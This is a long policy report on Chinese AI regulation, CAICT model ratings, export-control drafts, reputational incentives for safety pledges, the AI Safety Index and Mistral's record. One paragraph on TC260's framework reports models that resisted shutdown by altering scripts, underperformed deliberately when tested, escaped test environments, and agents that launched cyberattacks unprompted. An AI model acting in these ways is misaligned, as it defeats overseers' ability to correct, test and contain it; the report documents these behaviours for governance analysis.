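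Labs have two main reporting duties. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, fix the model and tell the authorities. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require ordinary network operators to report a serious incident, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people, within four hours. By comparison, California gives frontier developers 15 days to report most incidents.

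The Chinese deadline is much stricter, but it applies to damage to networks and data. A lab probably wouldn't have to report discovering during testing that its model can help design a pathogen. TC260 published guidelines in September 2025 on how to grade and respond to AI incidents, but according to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, they don't explicitly address the most severe risks. Incident reports go to officials, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab has filed any.

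Regulators have started paying more attention to AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes joint guidelines from May 2026 that call on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments.

The binding rules do little to address severe risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has said in an interview that Chinese regulation of the most advanced AI doesn't require regular red-teaming. According to the summary of the interview in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the regulation relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report to the government promptly.

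### TC260's framework on open weights and loss of control

Since issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC has kept its influence through TC260 rather than rushing to make more binding law. TC260 updates its AI Safety Governance Framework every year, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. The framework is guidance, so a lab that ignores it doesn't break the law.

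TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticizes both closed and open models. The company alone designs a closed model's safety mechanisms, and outsiders can hardly audit them. TC260 makes the familiar criticism of open models that users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix every copy.

The previous version had already warned that criminals could use open models to train "malicious models". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted this warning but found the technical remedy unsatisfying, because it only called for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others.

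Loss of control has become more prominent with each version. According to The Straits Times, the 2024 text already included a scenario in which AI obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power. The 2025 text added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Version 3.0 keeps the principle and adds behaviour that developers have already reported. Some models refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script, some deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 also warns that an agent may start a cyberattack on its own initiative to complete a legitimate task.

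Outsiders can ask a lab whether it has tested its model for behaviours such as resisting shutdown or hiding its abilities from evaluators. A Chinese lab can't easily dismiss these questions as foreign worries, because the regulator's own committee considers the behaviours important. But the framework is not evidence that any lab follows it.

### CAICT's ratings without names

The state tests some models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 CAICT, the state think tank behind the industry's safety commitments, rated 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. One got the best rating, "controllable" risk. Three were low risk, nine medium and two high.

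CAICT published the details that November, and they are more worrying than the ratings suggest. *AI Safety in China* reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, and fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them.

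DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published results like these themselves. But CAICT left the model names off most of the results, so an outsider can't tell which two models were high risk, whether a lab's newer model was safer than its older one, or whether a lab's claims about its safeguards match what CAICT found. Anyone can download the models and test them again, but without the names they can't compare their results with an official rating.

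Only four models got one of the two best ratings, and Alibaba had nine in the test, so at least five of Alibaba's must have been medium or high risk. The totals are almost no help in working out how Zhipu and DeepSeek did. Zhipu could have all four of the best ratings or none, and DeepSeek's two models could be the two high-risk ones or among the safest.

CAICT could end the guessing by publishing the names. The labs presumably know their own results and could publish them too. An outsider can write to Z.ai or DeepSeek and ask for theirs. If labs share good ratings but withhold bad ones, readers will soon learn to treat a refusal as a sign of a bad rating.

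CAICT's 2026 round could be more useful. According to ChinAI, companies register to have their products assessed in June and July, and CAICT then issues certificates and publicises the results. A certificate is little use to a company unless it names the product, so outsiders should be able to connect at least some results to particular models. But companies choose whether to enter, so a lab that expects a bad result can stay out, and the certified models will then look safer than Chinese models in general. The round also covers products as different as smartphones and development platforms, so a reader should check which test a certificate is for.

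CAICT's choice of tests also reflects its priorities. *AI Safety in China* notes that CAICT's November 2025 report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because CAICT judged it very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. CAICT observed that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks.

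### From talks with labs to draft export controls

Until 2026, no Chinese rule dealt directly with publishing the weights of a powerful model. That year, the idea of controlling models in tiers gained ground. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) traces the idea to a group of legal scholars. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Another scholar, Huang Li, went further and called for a ban on publishing any weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems.

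The government was considering limits too. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials were also concerned about theft of Chinese technology and discussed making leaks of proprietary models an offence under the National Security Law, as RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports.

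On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) lists 14 of the 40 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. The draft broadly resembles Chen's proposal but sorts models differently.

| Tier | Chen's proposal, May 2026 | Draft catalogue, October 2026 |
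|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Labs file basic open-source technology with a regulator | Most AI technology stays freely exportable |
| Middle | Frontier technology needs a security assessment and falls under export controls | "Important" large models are restricted, with automatic licences for eligible open-source releases |
| Highest | Labs keep core national security technology closed, or open it only within strict limits | Exports of "core" large models are prohibited |

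The word "core" has a narrow meaning here. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explains that the ban would apply to the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Neither criterion measures how dangerous a model is. If Moonshot trained a model on public data and it was better at hacking than any other available, it would still not be "core".

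Other entries in the draft do address dangerous abilities. They would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Their effect depends heavily on how officials interpret them. CAICT's tests suggest that most capable coding models can write some malicious code, so a broad reading would stop nearly every open release. A narrow reading would cover only purpose-built hacking tools. The ministries' assurance that most AI will remain freely exportable points to the narrow reading.

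If the draft became final, a lab that wanted to publish weights would first have to check whether its model contained a listed technology. If it contained none, the lab could publish freely. The lab could not publish a model that contained a prohibited technology, and it would need a licence for one that contained a restricted technology, though an eligible open-source release would get the licence automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the controls would not cover access through apps, websites or programming interfaces, or technology that was already public. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would be an obvious candidate for the restricted list because it is good at finding software flaws, but anyone can already download its weights, so the controls would probably not apply to it.

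None of these accounts mentions a safety test that the model would have to pass. An automatic licence might require only a form, but it would still give officials a record of what a lab was about to publish, and perhaps a chance to intervene.

Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have issued a final catalogue by early December. But one part has applied since 16 October, requiring exporters to register certain transfers in advance until the new catalogue takes effect. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro two days later and published the weights in early November. If the model contains a listed technology, Moonshot should have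 registered it first, and an outsider can ask whether it did.

Observers disagree about whether Beijing is moving away from open weights. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, an American think tank, sees the draft as a sign that it may be. In *AI Safety in China*, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad conclude that the draft is "not the end of open weight". The automatic licences favour Wagner and Lindblad's view for now, but under the same system officials could easily tighten the rules later by narrowing the definition of an eligible release.

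### Accountability or passivity

One view is that Chinese firms have stronger baseline accountability than Western ones in some respects. DeepSeek can't legally launch a chatbot in China without an assessment, and it has to report serious security incidents within hours. Magic, which is about as small, has no comparable duty in the United States. A Chinese lab also has far more to lose by ignoring its regulator than a Seoul signatory has by ignoring its pledge, because the regulator can bar it from its home market.

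Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index have criticized deferring to regulators as "complete passivity". They object that a lab that waits for instructions does nothing about dangers its regulator hasn't addressed yet.

The reviewers have the better argument on severe risks. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* quotes Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group as saying that China still "imposes modest requirements on foundation models". A lab could therefore comply with every rule and never test whether its model helps with a biological attack. The missing entries for DeepSeek and Alibaba in the index's sheets on dangerous capabilities are what one would expect if they tested only what the law requires.

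The Chinese state's power to stop any release it dislikes is a good reason for labs to defer to it only if the state knows what each model can do. In practice, the lab knows its model best, and if it hasn't run the tests, it has nothing to report. The case for deference is stronger for harms such as deepfakes and leaks of personal data, where the rules are specific and the regulator can check compliance itself.

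The charge of passivity fits some Chinese labs less well than others. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and Moonshot filtered hacking data out of K3.1 Pro, and no published rule seems to have required either. But Z.ai had taken part in the Commerce Ministry's talks about a month before its delay, and Moonshot announced its filter eight days after the draft export controls came out. Outsiders can't tell whether these labs acted on their own initiative or on a hint from officials. The difference matters a lot for judging the labs' motives but less for predicting their behaviour, since a lab that responds to official hints will probably keep doing so.

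The rules may also become stricter. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that Xi's speech in July would probably lead to more model testing before release and tighter limits on what labs can publish. If that happens, deferring to regulators will protect people better than it does now.

### What official approval tells an outsider

People sometimes argue that a Chinese model must be reasonably safe because Beijing allowed its release. The strength of this argument depends on what officials did before allowing it.

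| What happened | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The CAC listed the lab's chatbot | The service met the content rules when it registered | Whether the model can help with an attack, and how the downloaded weights behave |
| CAICT certified the model | That version passed that test | Other risks and later versions |
| The lab registered an open release with the Commerce Ministry | Officials knew about the release beforehand | Whether anyone tested the model |
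| Officials allowed the weights to go out | They did not see an unacceptable risk to China | How large the risk is, especially to other countries |

The last row needs the most care. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the government can certainly stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. It follows that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. But as Webster points out, they were weighing the risk against large benefits, including foreign users, prestige and a challenge to expensive American models, so they could have accepted a considerable danger.

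Officials may also have allowed a release without measuring the danger. Webster suggests they may expect American labs, whose models are some months ahead, to run into any serious trouble first, giving China time to block later releases. This is a reasonable strategy for a country that is slightly behind, but outsiders can't infer from permission given on this basis what tests of the model would show.

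Beijing also worries about somewhat different risks than others do. China can watch its own internet closely and strengthen its most important systems, so it may be less exposed to a criminal with a downloaded model than a hospital in another country is. Nearly every model gets permission, so having it doesn't show that a model is safer than the rest. The 15 models that CAICT rated were all open-source, so people could already download the two found to be high risk.

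A refusal would be much stronger evidence, because Beijing would be giving up benefits that it clearly values. But outsiders might never hear of one, and might notice only that a lab had missed its announced date for releasing its weights. An unconditional promise would still count as broken, but the verdict should include a note that the lab may have been following orders it couldn't disclose.

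## Weighing reputation as a reason to keep a pledge

Even where no law makes a lab keep its safety pledge, it may fear how others will react if it doesn't. That fear gives the lab a reason to keep the pledge only if someone would notice a breach, care about it, and be able to withhold something the lab needs. Outsiders can't check the claims of many small labs, so their breaches go unnoticed. Even an obvious breach may do a lab little harm. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax both missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework in February 2025. Eleven months later they went public in Hong Kong, raising more than $1 billion between them.

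### Who could punish a small lab

Customers can take their money elsewhere, but they seem to choose models mainly for price, ability and control over their own data. Some want weaker safeguards. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the labs couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. It then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The weak safeguards that CAISI found in GLM-5.2 ought to hurt Z.ai's reputation, but they made the model more useful to a legitimate customer.

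People who download a model for free have even less to withhold, though they care about getting it. Z.ai's product director, Zixuan Li, has said that the company needs to be open "for people to use our models". A lab that missed a promised release date for its weights would annoy these users at once. Reputation therefore gives a lab a much better reason to keep a promise to publish weights than to keep a promise to hold them back.

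Cloud companies could refuse to host a model, but they earn money when people use it. Microsoft and Amazon added DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud services within about ten days of its release in January 2025. Almost immediately afterwards, Cisco researchers reported that R1 had failed to block any of the fifty harmful prompts in their test.

Staff and recruits may care more about whether a lab keeps its pledges. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Fortune later reported that OpenAI never gave the team the fifth of its computing power it had publicly promised. Such departures would hurt a small lab more. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety centre had "10+" technical staff, so three resignations could remove almost a third of the team. But a lab that never promised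 much may not have hired people who would resign over safety.

Foreign governments can shut a lab out of a market. DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025 after the privacy regulator objected to how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned in late April. The company evidently changes its conduct when it faces a definite loss and knows how to end it. But the regulator was enforcing a privacy law, and no government is known to have closed its market to a small lab for breaking a voluntary safety pledge.

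### Cheap and costly pledges

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by going back on it. A lab can make such a statement whether or not it intends to keep its word, so outsiders learn little from it about the lab's intentions. A pledge is more than cheap talk if the lab gives something up to make it, or will lose something definite by breaking it.

In October 2025, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Zhang may well have meant it, and no corporate leader at the other eight companies in the institute's index had signed. But the signature didn't oblige Z.ai to stop any project or accept any limit on its models.

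Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and, according to the Future of Life Institute, gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company that didn't care about those two limits would have had a strong reason to take the money. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic cares about them, but it is weak evidence about the company's other promises.

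A small lab could stake something on a pledge without turning down a government. It could, for example, promise to refund business customers if it released a new version that a named outside evaluator hadn't tested. To judge how much a lab has staked, outsiders can ask what a lab with no interest in safety would lose by making the same pledge. Z.ai may have lost nothing by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, so the delay does poorly by this standard.

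Cheap statements still have some use. They give critics exact words to quote and give employees something to cite in an internal argument.

### The AI Safety Index

The main public scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded the areas they knew best, using evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

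| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No |
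| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

The scores run from 0 to 4.3, and a small difference can change the letter grade. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 between the last two editions, which took it from a C+ to a C. Moonshot, Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic are not in the index, so they can't lose standing through it.

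Z.ai's answers to the 35-question survey are useful because they put the company on record. Z.ai said that it had no official safety framework, which supports the verdict that it broke the promise it made at Seoul. It said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but hadn't published it because the field was changing so quickly. It also claimed that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, and that it had tested this. That can apply only to Z.ai's own service, not to downloaded copies.

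Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't recalculate a published grade or see whether one harsh reviewer lowered it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a reason for every score they gave on the White House commitments.

The institute also relies mainly on public documents. It acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. A dishonest lab could therefore get a better grade than a secretive one.

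The publisher is also an advocacy group. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's superintelligence letter. Z.ai did well on both. Answering the survey at least gives the public information, but endorsing the letter is a political position, not a safety practice. If all the indicators in that area counted equally, these two would make up only a thirtieth of the overall score, so they can't explain much of the ranking.

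A newer scorecard may matter more to customers. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company tests open models on its own machines without outside filters, so the results should be closer to what an attacker could get from a downloaded model. Buyers can use the index to choose a product, but it doesn't show whether the developer has kept a promise. Naver and Reflection AI supported the list of risks that accompanies the index, a tie to keep in mind when reading their scores.

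### Whether grades change what labs do

Z.ai and DeepSeek improved more than any other company between the two 2025 editions, by 0.50 and 0.65 points. These gains are weak evidence that failing grades shamed the companies into doing better, because the Future of Life Institute also changed its method. The Winter edition gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation for the first time, replaced some indicators and added two people to the panel. DeepSeek gained the most even though it hadn't answered the survey or published a framework, so the new method probably explains much of its rise.

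Both companies' scores then fell in 2026, and Alibaba's fell by 0.11. The institute had changed the panel again and added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so the lower scores don't prove that the companies behaved worse either.

The institute's recommendations are better evidence than its scores. In December 2025 it advised Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. In July 2026 it gave all three the same advice, because none had published either. The interval was short for writing such documents, but Z.ai's framework was already more than a year overdue.

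Meta is the strongest case of a company that may have responded to reputational pressure. The institute urged it in December to complete the survey, and it did so for the next edition. It also published a fuller safety framework, and its grade rose. But reviewers linked its change in attitude to a change in leadership, and California's law on frontier developers had taken effect in January. xAI had answered the previous survey but ignored this one.

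The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies had answered it. He named no policy that a company had changed as a result. The response rate had fallen from five of eight companies to five of nine.

The companies' public replies don't suggest that the grades had much effect. American Bazaar reported that, after the Winter edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities", and xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies." Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models. None of them said it would change a policy because of its grade.

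A lab can get a very poor grade and still find a large audience. By 2 September, about two months after Z.ai received its D-, the two versions of GLM-5.3 had more than 530,000 downloads in total. We can't tell whether a better grade would have brought more.

### Evidence from other industries

Voluntary pledges have a longer record in the chemical industry than in AI. After a gas leak killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care, with codes of practice on safety and pollution. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections, and the industry's trade association didn't expel members that fell short.

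King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They found no evidence that joining made companies clean up faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

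The same two researchers found that the programme did better on accidents, which it seems to have cut by about two thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion is obvious and expensive for the company, while slow progress in cutting emissions is hard to notice and costs it little. If the same is true of AI, labs will take more care to prevent a public disaster than to complete tests that nobody sees.

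The evidence on ratings is somewhat more encouraging. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with poor environmental ratings later cut their emissions more than other companies did. The effect was stronger in heavily regulated industries and where improvements were cheap. Short and Toffel (2010) found that American plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so when regulators were watching closely. Both studies suggest that reputation works best alongside regulation and is a poor substitute for it.

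These findings apply only partly to AI. The Seoul commitments resemble early Responsible Care because nobody inspects the signatories or expels those that break their word. But American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers could measure whether a plant had improved. AI labs have no comparable duty to report how dangerous their models are, which probably makes reputation weaker in AI than it was in chemicals. Twenty signatories are also too few for a statistical comparison like King and Lenox's, but journalists and watchdogs can follow a small number of labs more easily than hundreds of chemical companies.

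### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

Investors could punish a lab for breaking a pledge by selling its shares or refusing to fund it, but they would first need a reason to think the breach would lose them money. The best place to look for such a reason is the lab's listing document, which has to describe the main risks to its business. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, and MiniMax listed the next day. Both companies' listing documents are free to read on the stock exchange's website.

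The most concrete risks that Zhipu and MiniMax disclosed have little to do with safety pledges. Zhipu said it was on the US Entity List, which means American companies need a licence to sell it certain technology. MiniMax said Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery were suing it over copyright. Both companies also warned in general terms that harmful or unlawful output could damage their reputations and lead to penalties.

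A risk warning does not commit a company to preventing the harm. It may protect the company, because shareholders who lose money in a scandal will find it harder to claim they weren't warned. But Hong Kong law can make a company and its directors pay for untrue statements in a prospectus, so a specific promise in a prospectus carries much more financial risk than the same promise in a blog post.

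An outsider can search the prospectus and later annual reports for the Seoul commitments by name. If they don't appear, the company has given investors no sign that breaking them would matter to its business. If the company says in these documents that it follows the commitments, the outsider can ask its investor relations staff where the missing framework is. Listed companies in Hong Kong also publish yearly reports on environmental, social and governance matters, which may include safety spending, staff numbers or audits.

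### Sanctions threats over copying

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, the US government threatened Chinese labs with sanctions over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The White House science adviser had accused Moonshot of using distillation for K3. Uren quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

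These threats give Moonshot a reason to avoid copying, or to hide it better, but little reason to test its models more thoroughly. Keeping every safety pledge wouldn't rebut the accusation. The accusation's importance is also disputed, since Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, though one might expect a competitor of Moonshot to say the opposite.

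The threats could even make reputation a weaker reason to keep a pledge. A lab that expects to lose access to American technology whatever it does has less to gain from a good name in the United States. The penalty may also be milder than it sounds. Zhipu had been on the Entity List since January 2025, but Hugging Face, an American company, could still use its model in July 2026. The list restricts what American companies sell to Zhipu but doesn't stop them from running its models.

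### When the leaders weaken their own pledges

A small lab's reputation also depends on how its rivals behave. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors did. A small lab that breaks a similar promise can now point out that the industry's richest companies have loosened or abandoned theirs.

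The grades did little to discourage this. Reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but between the last two editions its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework for its detailed thresholds and its commitment to outside reviews, which may well justify the better grade. But a lab reading these results could conclude that it can withdraw an important promise without losing marks if the rest of its framework improves.

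An outsider should therefore compare a small lab's pledge with its own earlier pledges first, and with those of the industry leaders second. A lab that weakens its pledge to match Anthropic's has still weakened it. A small lab that promises to hold back a dangerous model whatever its rivals do is now promising more than Anthropic on that point.

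## A complete judgement of one lab, Mistral

The French lab Mistral came last in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, with 0.33 out of 4.3. That score doesn't measure how many promises Mistral broke, because the index also grades practices that Mistral never promised. Its pledges can be split into ten separate claims. Mistral has kept two and broken two, one is not yet due, and outsiders can't check the other five.

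### Collecting the pledges

Mistral's main pledges come from four places:

- Its founding aim, from April 2023. Mistral AI describes this as putting "frontier AI in everyone's hands" and returning control to users.
- Child-safety principles from the nonprofit Thorn, which Mistral and other AI companies adopted in April 2024. In its own version, Mistral AI promises to combat child abuse material throughout its products and to include ways for users to report problems or give feedback.
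- The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which Mistral signed with the first group of companies.
- The EU's Code of Practice, which Mistral signed in the summer of 2025, including the chapters on transparency and copyright as well as the one on safety.

Two other documents look like safety pledges but make others responsible. *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a rule that bans Mistral's customers from creating malware and getting around safety filters. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* notes that the card for this 2026 model makes deployers, the companies that build products on the model, responsible for safety.

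Mistral's leaders have added little to the list. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that the leaders consistently downplay, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of the most advanced AI.

### Ten claims and their verdicts

Applying the five questions (who is bound, to do what, when, by what measure, and who can see it) to these pledges gives ten claims. Most of the evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, which cover the period up to 3 June 2026, and from METR's list of frameworks as of December 2025. Anyone repeating a verdict should first check Mistral's site for newer documents.

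The confidence levels refer to the verdicts. Being very sure that nobody outside can check a claim says nothing about whether Mistral kept it.

| Claim | Main evidence | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework by February 2025 (Seoul) | None in December 2025 or June 2026 | Broken; very sure | A copy archived before the deadline |
| Tells the public how it carries out the commitments (Seoul) | No public account of its severe-risk work | Broken; fairly sure | An earlier page describing that work |
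| Tests for severe risks before release (Seoul) | No published tests for Large 3 | Cannot be checked; fairly sure | A test report dated before the release |
| Holds back a model whose risks it can't control (Seoul) | No published thresholds | Cannot be checked; very sure | Thresholds, with Large 3's results against them |
| Considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" (Seoul) | No known outside tests before release | Cannot be checked; very sure | A letter from an evaluator that had early access |
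| Invests in protecting unreleased weights (Seoul) | A theft of source code in 2026 | Cannot be checked; fairly sure | An independent report on Mistral's security |
| Gives the EU's AI Office any documents it owes for newer models (EU Code) | Only the AI Office would have them | Cannot be checked; very sure | A statement from the AI Office |
| Does the same for models released before August 2025 (EU Code) | The law allows until August 2027 | Not yet due; very sure | The deadline passing |
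| Gives users a way to send feedback (child safety) | Mistral's terms refer to feedback in its chatbot | Kept; fairly sure | A look at the chatbot that found no such option |
| Makes capable models available to everyone (founding aim) | Large 3's weights are public | Kept; very sure for Large 3 | A discovery that the public files were incomplete |

### The two broken promises

The easiest verdict to defend is that Mistral missed the deadline to publish a framework under the Seoul commitments. Sixteen months later, the Future of Life Institute still recorded that Mistral had signed the commitments but had not published a framework.

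Mistral was small when it made this promise. It says its hundredth employee joined on 30 September 2024, four months after Seoul. But Magic, another small lab, published a framework.

Mistral promised to tell the public how it carries out the commitments, but the promise has no date. A reasonable deadline is December 2025, when Mistral released Large 3, the first new version of its largest model after the Paris summit. In the Future of Life Institute's sheet on reporting serious incidents, Mistral's entries for notifying governments, publishing transparency reports and sharing information with other companies are all "No information found". The Seoul text lets companies withhold some sensitive details, but it's hard to see how that could cover everything about Mistral's process.

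This verdict is less certain because the commitments apply only to "frontier AI", and Mistral could argue that Large 3 never matched the most advanced models. Mistral's place in the index doesn't settle whether Large 3 counts as frontier AI, because the institute includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. But Mistral would find it hard to tell people worried about safety that it has never built frontier AI, because it says it exists to put frontier AI in everyone's hands.

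### Tests, outsiders and release conditions

For Large 3, the institute's sheets read "Not Mentioned" in all five areas of dangerous-capability testing, including biological weapons and hacking. They also have no information on how hard Mistral tried to draw out the model's abilities. Mistral could have described unpublished tests in the institute's survey, but didn't answer it. It may still have run some, so the verdict is "cannot be checked".

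Anyone with enough hardware can now test Large 3, because Mistral has published the weights. A university group could run it on CyberGym, the public hacking benchmark, and report how dangerous it is. But this wouldn't show whether Mistral had assessed this before the release.

Outsiders have tested Mistral's models after release. *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, gives the older model an overall safety rating of "Very Good" in French, the second-best of five grades. MLCommons tested the model with a filter on its answers, so the rating doesn't cover a downloaded copy without one. The rating also doesn't show whether outsiders had early access, which is the main subject of the Seoul promise on outside evaluations.

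Mistral has not publicly named any test result that would stop it from releasing a model's weights, though it can keep weights private when it wants to. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* call some of its weights "highly confidential" and require customers who receive them to report any leak immediately. These terms protect Mistral's property, but they don't indicate that it also sorts models by how dangerous they are. If it does, it could publish a short rule stating which test results would lead it to keep a model's weights private.

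In Seoul, Mistral promised to invest in protecting its unreleased weights. In May 2026, hackers from a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories containing Mistral's source code and training data, according to the Future of Life Institute, and threatened to leak them unless someone bought them. Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software kit for developers and said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. It is unclear from this statement whether the thieves obtained any unreleased weights. The theft counts against Mistral's security, but it doesn't show that Mistral broke its promise, because a company can invest heavily in protection and still lose files.

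### What Mistral may owe the AI Office

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety chapter of the EU Code covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting. It applies only to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of such models. Whether any of Mistral's models counts as one depends mostly on how much text Mistral trained it on.

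Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but uses about 41 billion for each token. By the usual formula, its first stage of training would pass the threshold after about 41 trillion tokens. Mistral didn't give the number of tokens when it released the model, and later training would add to the total, so Large 3 could be above or below the threshold.

The older Large 24.11 may have taken more computation to train. It has 123 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token, so training it on about 14 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens earlier in 2024. Mistral released Large 24.11 before August 2025, so even if the model is over the threshold, the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

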